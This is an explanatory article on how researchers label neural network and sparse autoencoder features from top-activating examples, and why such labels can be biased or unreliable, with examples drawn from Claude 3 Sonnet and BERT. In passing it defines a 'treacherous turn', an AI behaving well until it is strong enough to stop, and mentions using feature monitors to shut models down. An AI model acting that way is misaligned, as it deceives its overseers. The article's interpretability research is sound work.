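# The reliability and bias of human labels for neural network features

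## How people name features from their strongest examples

A feature label is a short description, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code", of what one small part of a neural network responds to. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, write these labels so that they can discuss what happens inside a network. They usually look up the handful of texts or images to which the part responds most strongly and name what those examples have in common. This is quick, and the names often look obviously right. But twenty top-ranked passages are a tiny and unusual sample of what the part does, and naming what they share takes judgment, so two people may choose different names.

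### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer changes these numbers, and the last layer predicts the next token. The numbers in between are the network's internal activity. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number there for a given input. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares a network's trained parameters to a compiled computer program and its internal activity to the program's variables, whose meaning a reader must know to understand the code.

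Naming neurons one by one works well for some of them. Image models contain neurons for curves, dog heads and cars, and a few of those interpretations have held up under long investigation. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues describe one that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, a mix too varied for a three-word label. In blinded tests on ordinary language models, Elhage and colleagues found that a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis for only about 35% of neurons.

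The favoured explanation for this mixing is the superposition hypothesis, according to which there are more useful concepts than neurons, so the network stores each concept as a pattern spread over many neurons. Each pattern is a direction in the space whose axes are the neurons. A space with many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another, and since any given text involves few concepts, the concepts seldom interfere with one another.

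Crowding may not be the only reason neurons mix contexts. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right and must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network guesses between two tokens every time, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the neuron that mixes two contexts because its loss is lower, even though nothing here is in superposition.

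A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the underlying directions. It is a small network that researchers train on the recorded activity of a larger one, so that it rewrites each list of activity *x* as a weighted sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

*dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, *fᵢ(x)* is that feature's activation (zero or positive), and *b* is a constant offset. Training pushes the SAE to reconstruct *x* closely with few active features, so most activations are zero. The set of directions, called the dictionary, is much larger than the set of neurons. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the dictionary they studied most closely. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34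 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token.

"Feature" here refers to both neurons and the directions an SAE finds. Some papers, including *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), prefer to call the directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that the model is supposed to represent. The separate term is reasonable because an SAE feature, unlike a neuron, is part of an approximation to the model rather than the model itself, and training the SAE again might produce different features.

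### A labelling session

To label feature 31,164,353 in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, Templeton and colleagues ran the model over a large body of public text, recorded the feature's activation at every token, and ranked the passages by their highest activation. The rater sees short snippets from the top 20, with each token shaded from white (no activation) to orange (the strongest). One snippet mentions a huge park next to the Golden Gate Bridge, another is about guards on the bridge, a third compares another structure's colouring to it, and a fourth comes from travellers hurrying to see it before sunset. The rater checks possible descriptions, such as "bridges", "San Francisco" or "sightseeing", against the snippets and the shading, and chooses "Golden Gate Bridge" because it fits them all most closely.

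The label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the highest of the feature's non-zero activations. At lower activations, the same feature responds to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, tourist attractions and monuments. Researchers can use a rubric to score how quickly the label's fit declines as activation falls. A rater who reads only the top 20 examples will miss any weaker ones about the Alamo or Alcatraz.

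Other features take more testing to name. One feature in the smallest dictionary fired on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a piece of Python code. Templeton and colleagues tried similar bugs in two other programming languages, and it fired again. It did not fire on misspellings in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. It then fired on a division by zero and on invalid input to a function, which ruled out "typos in code" as well. They settled on "code error", but added that they had not shown the feature to cover every kind of error. They labelled the feature properly, because each new input could have disproved their current hypothesis, but the process is slow.

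Even with good examples, raters still choose how to word a label. Templeton and colleagues named one feature "treacherous turns". In AI safety, this phrase refers to an AI system behaving well until it is strong enough to stop. The examples they show for the feature describe a company's buyer who changes course once the deal is complete, a prosecutor who need not keep a promise, and a platform that introduces advertising after becoming dominant. The label "bait and switch" would fit these examples about as well and sound much less alarming.

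Most labels are very short. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyses 722 features that people had labelled for an earlier project on tracing computations in language models. The labels average 2.98 words. Only 235 different labels cover the 722 features, and 101 features share the label "plural nouns". The original annotator's notes show that some of these 101 features differ, with one active in algebra and another in scientific writing, but the label omits this difference. The paper estimates that someone who reads a label in this collection must still choose among the equivalent of about seven features.

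### What a label can be taken to mean

Someone who calls a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

A label is *specific* if the concept it names is present when the feature is active. Bricken and colleagues tested this for a feature they had labelled "Arabic script", a convenient case because a computer can recognise the script from its character codes. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active.

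*Sensitivity* is how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present. The Arabic feature did less well on this measure. It did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired on them instead. A list of the first feature's strongest examples would have shown neither the missed prefixes nor the second feature.

Researchers can test a label by changing the feature and checking whether the model's output changes in the way the label suggests. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. Researchers can also increase a feature's activation, which they call steering. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This is striking evidence that the label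 is broadly right, but weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength, because the experimenters usually had to go beyond any value seen in the data to get an interesting result.

Templeton and colleagues note that a feature could respond to something quite consistently yet have no function in the model. They also found sensitivity much harder to measure than specificity, since it requires a representative sample of texts about the concept. In a basic check of the Golden Gate feature, they found that the feature fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

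Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) ran a more systematic test in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of the new ones activated the feature. The procedure uses no labels, so a bad label cannot cause a low score. Among 1,347 features of a small Google model that had scored well on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges also checked whether the new passages were poor imitations. Without knowing which passages were which, they rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages.

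So about 6% of apparently clear features miss at least half of what they seem to be about. Tian and colleagues had already dropped rare features and those that stopped firing when their examples were cut short, which probably left them with the simpler cases. They illustrate why this matters with a feature labelled "harmful requests". If it fires on all harmful requests, studying it may reveal how the model handles them in general, but if it fires on an arbitrary subset, studying it reveals only how the model handles that subset. The top examples look the same in either case. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" doesn't fire on some relevant cases because a narrower one such as "algebra" fires instead. *A is for Absorption* (2024) documents this across many SAEs.

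Papers often report specificity and sensitivity as "precision" and "recall", and here a reader has to be careful, because authors use the words in opposite ways. The terms come from classification, where one thing is the prediction and the other is the truth, and a feature can play either part. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) takes human annotations as the truth, so the share of active inputs that contain the concept is precision. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, take the neuron's activity as the truth and ask how well the concept predicts it, so the very same share is recall. They acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary and that the literature conflicts. "Specificity" here always means how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and "sensitivity" how often the feature is active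 when the concept is present. (In medical testing "specificity" is something else, the share of healthy people who test negative.)

A small example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows why both numbers matter. Suppose a neuron responds to pets, and the test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. Four candidate labels score as follows, with the terms defined above in place of theirs.

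| Label | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds only to pets, raters who see only the pictures that activate it will accept "animal" as readily as "pet", since every picture shows an animal. Yet Oikarinen and colleagues think that showing raters the most strongly activating inputs and asking whether the label fits is perhaps the most common way to evaluate a label. The method is common largely because the alternative takes much more work. To discover that "animal" is too broad, someone has to look for animals among the inputs that don't activate the neuron, and for most features those are nearly all the inputs.

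### Reliability and validity

A label can be reliable without being valid. It is reliable if repeated judgments of the same feature agree, whether they come from different raters or from one rater on different days, and valid if it is true of the feature. Ten people who read the same twenty passages about the Golden Gate Bridge will very likely write the same label. Their agreement is good evidence that the passages are clear, but much weaker evidence about the thousands of passages none of them saw, because all ten would make the same mistake for the same reason. Different labels can also both be right, as when one rater writes "plural nouns" and another writes the more informative "plural nouns in algebra".

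Studies do not always measure both the reliability and the bias of human labels. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgment. They had an annotator score 412 slices of the activation range from 162 features and neurons. To guard against favouring the SAE features, he was not told whether each slice came from a feature or a neuron. He had co-written the paper, and because he was the only annotator, the study could not show whether a second person would have given the same scores.

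### Why people now label only a small part

Researchers want trustworthy labels so that they can identify which concepts contributed to a particular answer, monitor a deployed model for signs of worrying concepts, or adjust its behaviour by turning a named feature up or down. Templeton and colleagues labelled features for scam emails, secrecy and the development of biological weapons with such uses in mind, but warned against reading much into the mere existence of these features.

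There are too many features for people to label by hand. Of the 34 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, about 12 million were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. At one minute per label, one person would need about a hundred working years to label those 12 million, which come from one layer of one model from 2024. McDougall and colleagues have since released SAEs for every layer of five Google models, with dictionaries of up to a million features each. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their top activations, now offers search over 50 million features and other directions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, call labelling every feature by hand infeasible, and language models now write most labels.

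People still interpret a feature themselves when it matters to an argument. In circuit tracing, for example, researchers map which features influenced which others on the way to a single output, then group the features by role by hand. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced person. This step is also being automated. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a pipeline in which a language model groups the features using their written descriptions, so any error in a description carries over into the map.

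The features that people label by hand are far from a random sample. Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked the Arabic feature and its companions for being easy to analyse, and Templeton and colleagues chose the Golden Gate Bridge feature and the others presented with it for their straightforward interpretations. These are sensible choices for showing that clear features exist, but they are a poor guide to how well a hand-written label fits a typical feature.

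## Why the strongest examples can mislead a careful reader

A rater can carefully read twenty of a feature's strongest examples, write a label that fits all of them, and still be wrong about the feature. Part of the explanation is statistical, since a sample is only informative about the population it came from. Another part comes from psychological research, dating back to 1960, on how people test their guesses about hidden rules.

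### Twenty out of twenty

Suppose that a rater already has a label, draws 20 examples at random from all the inputs on which the feature is active, and finds that the label fits all 20. If the label's true specificity is *p*, the chance of this result is *p*²⁰. That chance drops to 5% at

$$p = 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$$

so the rater can say with 95% confidence that the specificity is at least 86%. This is a lot to learn from 20 examples. (Raising the bound to 99% would take about 300 examples without a miss.)

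The calculation does not carry over to top-activating examples, because they are not a random sample. If a feature has 10,000 activations, the top 20 are the highest 0.2%. A rater who drew 20 examples at random from the top 1,000 would have a bound for only those 1,000, not the other 9,000. A rater who writes the label after reading the examples also chooses it to fit them, so a perfect score on the same 20 is nearly guaranteed. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to test a label on data that was not used to produce it.

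A label can fit all of a feature's strongest examples and still fail on many weaker ones. Suppose a feature has 10,000 activations, sorted from strongest to weakest and divided into ten groups of 1,000. The label fits 100% of the examples in the strongest group and 30% in the weakest, falling in equal steps in between. It therefore fits 6,500 examples overall, a specificity of 65%. A reader who checks only the 20 strongest examples will find no misfits, while 20 random examples would include about seven on average. The chance that a random sample of 20 contains no misfits is roughly 1 in 5,500.

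The overall specificity depends on the assumption of equal steps. It would be 37% if the fit dropped to 30% immediately below the top tenth, and 93% if the fit stayed at 100% until the lowest tenth. The top examples look the same in all these cases, so finding out which is typical requires measurements from lower in the activation range.

People also disagree about whether every activation should count equally. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post about Templeton and colleagues' work, objects to naming features after their strongest examples and compares the practice to calling water "the drowning liquid". Its author estimated by eye from a published graph that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits less than 10% of that feature's activations. A commenter replied that strong activations matter more, because removing weak ones does less harm to the model's predictions,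 and suggested weighting each activation by its strength.

Weighting cases by activation strength can greatly change how well a label appears to fit. If the activations in each tenth of the invented feature are half as strong as those in the tenth above, the label fits 92% of the total activation but only 65% of the cases. The right figure depends on what the label is for. Someone who steers a model by turning the feature up very high mostly needs the label to fit the top of the range. But someone who wants to shut a model down whenever its "code error" feature is active also needs the label to fit the weak activations, or at least a threshold that excludes them. According to the forum post, a higher threshold would let some real errors through.

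The most extreme input can also be odd. Researchers who study image models sometimes compute an artificial image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, borrow an example of a neuron that responds to random static, for which the computed image may be a plain grey square that looks nothing like static.

### Testing a guess from one side

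An unrepresentative sample would mislead people less if they looked for counterexamples, but Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, found that they often don't. He asked 29 psychology students to discover a simple rule, "three numbers in increasing order", and told them that 2, 4, 6 fitted it. The students wrote down triples of their own, with a reason for each, and after every triple he told them whether it fitted. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

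Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. Twenty-two first announced a wrong rule, nearly always one that was too narrow, and one student never announced a rule. A 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, got a yes each time, and announced that the rule was to keep adding two. Of the 22 who were wrong, 15 had not tried any triple that broke a pattern they had in mind. The successful students tried eight triples on average before they announced a rule, and the others tried fewer than four. One of the successful students tried 6-4-2, which did not fit, and later 8-54-98 and 1-17-23, which did.

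Wason took his results as a warning about relying on confirming evidence. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) judged the students less harshly. They argued that people follow a *positive test strategy*, examining cases where they expect to find a property or already know it is present. This strategy fails in the 2-4-6 task because every triple that increases by two also increases, so a student who tries only such triples can never get a no. It would have worked well if the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", because the triple 1-3-5 would have refuted "increasing by two" at once.

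Klayman and Ha distinguish two kinds of positive test. In a *positive hypothesis test*, a person takes a case that fits the guess and checks whether it has the property, as Wason's students did. In a *positive target test*, a person takes a case known to have the property and checks whether it fits the guess. For a feature, the guess is the label, and the cases with the property are the inputs that activate the feature. A rater testing the label "Golden Gate Bridge" could run a positive hypothesis test by finding new passages about the bridge and checking whether they activate the feature. Reading top-activating examples is a positive target test, since the rater knows that the feature is active and looks for the concept.

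Raters who read only active examples therefore cannot discover that their label is too broad. Wason's students had the opposite problem, because they could not discover that their guess was too narrow. The table shows the possibilities for an invented feature that responds to all dogs and nothing else.

| Label | Type of error | Feature active, concept absent | Concept present, feature inactive |
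|---|---|---|---|
| dog | none | none | none |
| poodle | too narrow | a labrador | none |
| animal | too broad | none | a horse |
| pet | overlapping | a stray dog | a cat |
| dog lead | merely correlated | a dog running loose | a lead on a hook |

Active examples can only reveal the errors in the third column, which lower a label's specificity. The errors in the fourth column lower its sensitivity, and a rater could read all 10,000 active examples without meeting one. (Klayman and Ha also consider a guess that has no overlap with the truth. This is unlikely for a label that someone wrote after looking at active examples.)

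Familiar problems with features fit the same scheme. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a label for a polysemantic feature is too narrow if it names only one of the things the feature responds to. A label that omits a necessary context, such as "bird" for a feature that responds only to flying birds, is too broad. Labels for absorbed features, such as the "mathematics" feature that misses some algebra, are also too broad.

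Active examples can expose a label that is too narrow only if the rater looks at a wide enough range of them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes neurons that seemed to respond to the names of particular types of athlete, but turned out to be more general sport neurons when the researchers looked at which tokens activated them most on average. Similarly, if the top twenty pictures for the invented dog feature all showed poodles, a rater would have no reason to doubt the label "poodle".

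### When positive testing is sensible

Klayman and Ha show that concentrating on inputs where the feature is inactive is usually a poor use of a rater's effort. A single counterexample can refute a guess, while no number of confirmations can prove it, but looking for counterexamples is different from looking at cases that the guess excludes. Concentrating on those cases can make counterexamples harder to find.

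Klayman and Ha's argument depends on how common the property is. Suppose a feature is active on 1 input in 1,000, the labelled concept is equally common, and half the active inputs contain the concept. A rater who reads random active examples finds an error in about half of them. A rater who looks for the concept in random inactive examples has to read about 2,000 to find an error. Klayman and Ha prove that positive tests are more likely to uncover errors whenever the property is present in fewer than half of all cases and the guess covers about as many cases as the property does. They find that this advantage generally holds even when the best possible rule makes some mistakes, which is the realistic case for features.

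Features in an SAE are rare by design, so the first condition holds, but the second often may not. Suppose a rater gives a feature a label that fits ten times as many inputs as activate it, including all those that do, as "animal" might for a dog feature. Every active example then fits the label, so checking active examples reveals no errors. But nine out of ten inputs with animals in them leave the feature inactive, so a rater who tried a handful of new animal pictures would soon notice the problem. Trying new inputs that fit the label is the other kind of positive test. Klayman and Ha defend a strategy that includes both kinds, and a rater who stops at the top examples has used only one.

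An easier fix is to put some inactive examples next to the active ones. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this when it instructs a language model to write labels. The model must list concepts that the strongest examples share, then rule out any that also appear in the inactive examples. This would eliminate a very broad label such as "text in English", but it is much less effective against moderately broad ones. In the animal example, fewer than 1% of inactive inputs contain an animal, so a random sample of 20 has only about a one in six chance of including a counterexample.

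Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well scoring methods detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. They took neurons with a known best concept and made the concept too broad by doubling the number of inputs that counted as containing it. A score based only on highly activating inputs did not drop for any neuron. When they instead made the concept too narrow by removing half its inputs, the same score dropped for almost 99% of neurons. They also calculated the correlation between concept and activation on a mixture of 25 highly activating and 25 random inputs. This detected the overly broad concepts about 60% of the time, compared with over 99% when they drew all the inputs at random.

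Some researchers test a label on new examples of the concept. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) builds this check into an automated method for labelling neurons in image models, and reports that its concepts activate their neurons about 1.5 times as often as those of the best earlier method. But this check can't show whether a neuron also responds to other things, because, like Wason's students, it tries only examples that fit the hypothesis. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) describes a neuron labelled "building, dome" that was strongly activated by 90% of new pictures matching the label. The label would look excellent on that result alone, but 78% of the other pictures also activated the neuron strongly.

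### Labels that are merely correlated

A label that names something merely correlated with what activates the feature is harder to catch, because the dataset may not contain the evidence that would refute it. If dogs and leads always appear together in the photographs, the photographs can't show which of the two activates the feature, so someone has to make a picture that contains only one of them.

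Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran a similar test on features that supposedly represent reasoning. They selected the 100 features in each sparse autoencoder that best distinguished texts containing step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text. Then they took a few of the words or phrases that activate each feature most strongly and inserted them into text without any reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, including those with only small increases. In the study's main models, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large increase.

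They examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. A language model proposed what each feature might be detecting, wrote text without reasoning that should activate it, and paraphrased passages of reasoning so that they should not activate it. None of the 248 passed as a reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". Since these features activated on text without reasoning and failed to activate on paraphrased reasoning, their labels overlapped with the truth and were not simply too broad, which is how Oikarinen and colleagues classify spurious correlations.

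The result is strong evidence against calling these features "reasoning", but it doesn't show how often the label would be wrong on ordinary text. The language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a search that long can probably find some for most labels. Ma and colleagues also chose their features by comparing two collections of text rather than by reading top examples. Still, a rater would face the same difficulty, since a feature that responds to "Let's break down" will have top examples full of reasoning.

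### When the first guess colours the rest

A rater with no attachment to any particular label could make any of these errors. Confirmation bias in the strict sense is a further problem, in which someone who already has a guess reads the remaining evidence as support for it. Klayman and Ha complain that researchers have used the term for several different things. Positive testing alone does not require misreading any evidence.

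Raters can read the same example differently depending on the label they already have in mind. For the "treacherous turns" feature, a rater thinking of that phrase may read the passage about a platform that introduces advertising as strategic deception, while a rater thinking of "bait and switch" may read it as ordinary business. Both will feel that the passage has confirmed their guess. A rater may also dismiss a passage that doesn't fit the label as noise, when it is the first sign that the feature is polysemantic.

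Wason's students often held on to their first guess. In 18 of the 22 cases where a student's first announced rule was wrong, the rule included the reason the student had given for the first triple. After hearing that a rule was wrong, students chose a next triple that still fitted it more than half the time. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing that it was new. The first guess could well have a stronger influence in labelling, because a rater has to decide whether a passage fits, whereas Wason's students were given a clear yes or no each time.

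Other kinds of annotation raise the same concern. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that annotators who meet an ambiguous object tend to favour patterns that agree with their initial judgment. It adds that reviewers bring biases too, and may miss errors or judge acceptable annotations too harshly. The guide offers this as practical advice, not as an experimental finding. *The LLM Effect* (2024) raises a related concern about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first information one receives, among annotators who start from labels suggested by a language model. Those annotators did question the suggestions at first, however. Anyone who looks up a feature on a website that already displays a label is in a similar position.

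No published experiment appears to isolate confirmation bias in the labelling of neural network features, at least among machine-learning preprints. The nearest design is a user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Its 21 initial participants looked at the five top-activating images for each of two features, leafless branches and bodies of water. They named each concept, then predicted how strongly the feature would respond to each part of ten more images. But every participant worked from their own first guess, so there was no comparison group that started with a different guess or none. The researchers also excluded people whose labels for both features were missing or very vague, and features with such clear subjects would leave little room for bias.

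A better experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could give two groups of raters the same twenty ambiguous passages, ordered so that the early passages suggest a different label to each group, and compare their final labels. They could also show some raters a plausible but wrong label beforehand. Until someone does this, confirmation bias in feature labelling is a reasonable inference from other tasks, and its size is unknown.

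### Making labels easier to refute

*Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) found that students consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with them. This suggests having someone other than a label's writer check it. Klayman and Ha describe a version of the 2-4-6 task in which the experimenter sorted triples into two named categories, "DAX" and "MED", instead of answering yes or no. People did much better, though they used even fewer negative tests than usual. They now had two rules to find, and a positive test of one could reveal a mistake in the other. A rater could similarly try to describe both what activates a feature and what does not.

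Language models benefit from similar advice. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven models from 2025 and earlier a version of Wason's task with various hidden rules. With the basic instructions, every model proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than contradicted it. Asking the models to find two complementary rules, or to try opposites, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among models that reason at length before answering. The hidden rules were mostly broad, which makes positive testing less effective, as the paper acknowledges. The findings also apply more directly to a model that designs its own tests of a feature than to one that is given a fixed list of examples.

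Leavitt and Morcos make the broadest case for stricter testing, arguing that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition and too rarely state falsifiable hypotheses. They warn that looking through examples can become a "Rorschach test" in which researchers see their own expectations. They mainly advise researchers to say in advance what result would count against a claim, to show where the chosen examples fall in the full distribution, and to be most sceptical of whatever feels most intuitive. They support this with case studies of misleading methods, but don't measure how often raters fool themselves. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that methods which intervene on a network come closer to this standard, but still often lack predictable effects and clear criteria for failure.

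A name such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is too vague to test by itself. A rater could make it testable by predicting, before looking at any more examples, that at least 80% of activations drawn at random from the whole range will come from text about the bridge, and that at least 80% of new passages about the bridge will activate the feature. The exact thresholds matter less than fixing them in advance.

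## Do people find patterns where there are none?

A pattern in a feature's top examples is informative only if raters would seldom find one in examples the feature had not selected. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested this by mixing top-activating sentences with randomly chosen ones. It also compared neurons with random directions. Annotators seldom agreed on a pattern in the random sentences, but they found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons.

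### One neuron, three labels

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Bolukbasi and colleagues represented each sentence by 768 numbers from BERT's final layer, taken at a marker before the first word. These numbers, called the sentence's embedding, define a point in a 768-dimensional space. The researchers called each of the 768 positions a neuron and, for each one, ranked the sentences by their number in that position.

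Researchers used 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a general sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. On the Quora questions, the top examples for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. A rater would reasonably have labeled the neuron "song titles". In the question-answering passages, the top examples were about dated events, including a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940 and the band Queen signing a contract in 2010. In the top examples from the novels, characters took a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat.

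The model was the same each time. A rater who saw only one of these collections would have had no reason to doubt the label, and three raters who each saw a different collection would have written three unrelated labels.

### The blinded comparison

To find out how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and recorded any pattern that at least three of the ten shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Each set contained either the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers), or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which collection it came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

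| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The 14% figure counts only the random sets in which both annotators found a pattern. In the same data, annotators reported a pattern in 19 of their 58 individual judgments of random sets, or 33%. This rate is more relevant to someone who labels features alone, because they have no second annotator who might disagree.

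Some of these patterns may have been real. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the collections lean towards certain topics, so ten random sentences from Wikipedia may have something in common. Neither annotator found a pattern in any of the five random sets from Quora. The patterns in random sets also covered fewer sentences, about 5.1 out of ten on average, compared with 6.8 for neurons and 6.9 for random directions.

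The random sets cast doubt on the minimum that an earlier study set for counting something as a pattern. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) had graduate students look for patterns in the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons, with one student per neuron. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and an average of 3.6. A pattern had to appear in at least three fragments, which Geva and colleagues thought would be unlikely in randomly drawn sentences. But BERT's annotators often found patterns that met the same minimum in only ten random sentences, and 25 fragments offer far more chances because they contain 2,300 possible groups of three, compared with 120 in ten sentences. The patterns in Geva and colleagues' study also covered 65% to 80% of the fragments, which is better evidence because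 random sentences would probably produce lower coverage, though random directions might produce coverage that high.

### Why the random directions matter more

The random sentences show how often people find a pattern in examples chosen without any rule. The examples for the random directions were chosen by a rule, but an arbitrary one, because nothing in BERT's training favored these particular weighted sums. Both annotators still found a pattern in 82% of the sets of examples from these directions.

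One way to weigh a finding is to compare how often it turns up when a claim is true and when it is false. Annotators agreed on a pattern 5.8 times as often for neurons as for random sentences, so a pattern is fairly good evidence that something related to meaning selected the examples. For the claim that a neuron is a more meaningful unit than an arbitrary direction, the ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{neuron})}{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{random direction})} = \frac{0.80}{0.82} \approx 0.98$$

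A rater who began with even odds that a set came from a neuron rather than a random direction should put the chance of a neuron at 49% after seeing a pattern, so the pattern is almost no help in telling the two apart. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of how networks store concepts, similarly calls such patterns weak evidence for any particular account of how the network represents things.

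More careful raters could lower the 14% by rejecting loose patterns, but that would not solve the problem, because the patterns for random directions were as strong as those for neurons.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had seen something similar in image networks years earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked at the images that most strongly activated single units and random combinations of units. With both handwritten digits and photographs, the images for a random combination seemed to have as much in common as those for a single unit. The researchers judged this by eye and gave no counts.

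*Network Dissection* (2017) suggests the opposite. It used a computer to match the units of AlexNet, an early image classifier, against a fixed list of visual concepts. After a random rotation, which replaces every unit with a mixture of units, 80% fewer distinct concepts had a matching unit. The two results may be compatible, because the images that most activate a direction can look alike even if the direction does not match any one concept on the list.

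A third study, *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), suggests why BERT's neurons did no better than random directions. Networks usually apply an activation function, which changes each number separately, for example by setting negative values to zero. This gives the individual positions a special status that rotation destroys. The study repeated the rotation test on several image networks. Rotation made the units of an ordinary network less interpretable, but it did not do so in layers without an activation function, and in one network it made the units of such layers more interpretable. BERT applies no activation function to the numbers in its final embedding, so those 768 "neurons" may have been poor candidates for meaningful units. Neurons inside a layer, or the features of a sparse autoencoder, might well do better than random directions.

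### Where the patterns came from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could tell from an embedding, with high accuracy, which collection a sentence came from, so the collections occupy different regions of the embedding space. The Quora sentences furthest along a direction may therefore not resemble the sentences from novels furthest along the same direction.

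The collections also reached different activation levels. When the researchers compared two collections on the same neuron, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten top sentences from one collection activated the neuron less strongly than all ten from the other. Some labels may therefore conflict because one describes a stronger part of the neuron's activation range than the other.

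Narrow collections explain only why the pattern changes. The second proposed cause, that BERT places similar sentences close together, would explain why there is a pattern at all. The ten most north-easterly houses in a country are probably in one or two villages, so the people in them may well share an accent. In the same way, the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to come from a few clusters and share a topic, even if the direction does not represent that topic.

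To test this, the researchers took each top-activating sentence and measured how close it was to the other top sentences and to its ten nearest neighbours in the space. If the top sentences all come from one cluster, the two sets of measurements should look alike. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the average overlap was 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0004). The difference was less certain within each of the two Wikipedia collections (p = 0.09 and 0.06). Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns arise mainly from clustering. But both overlaps are small, so the test is better evidence that clustering contributes to the patterns than that it is their main cause.

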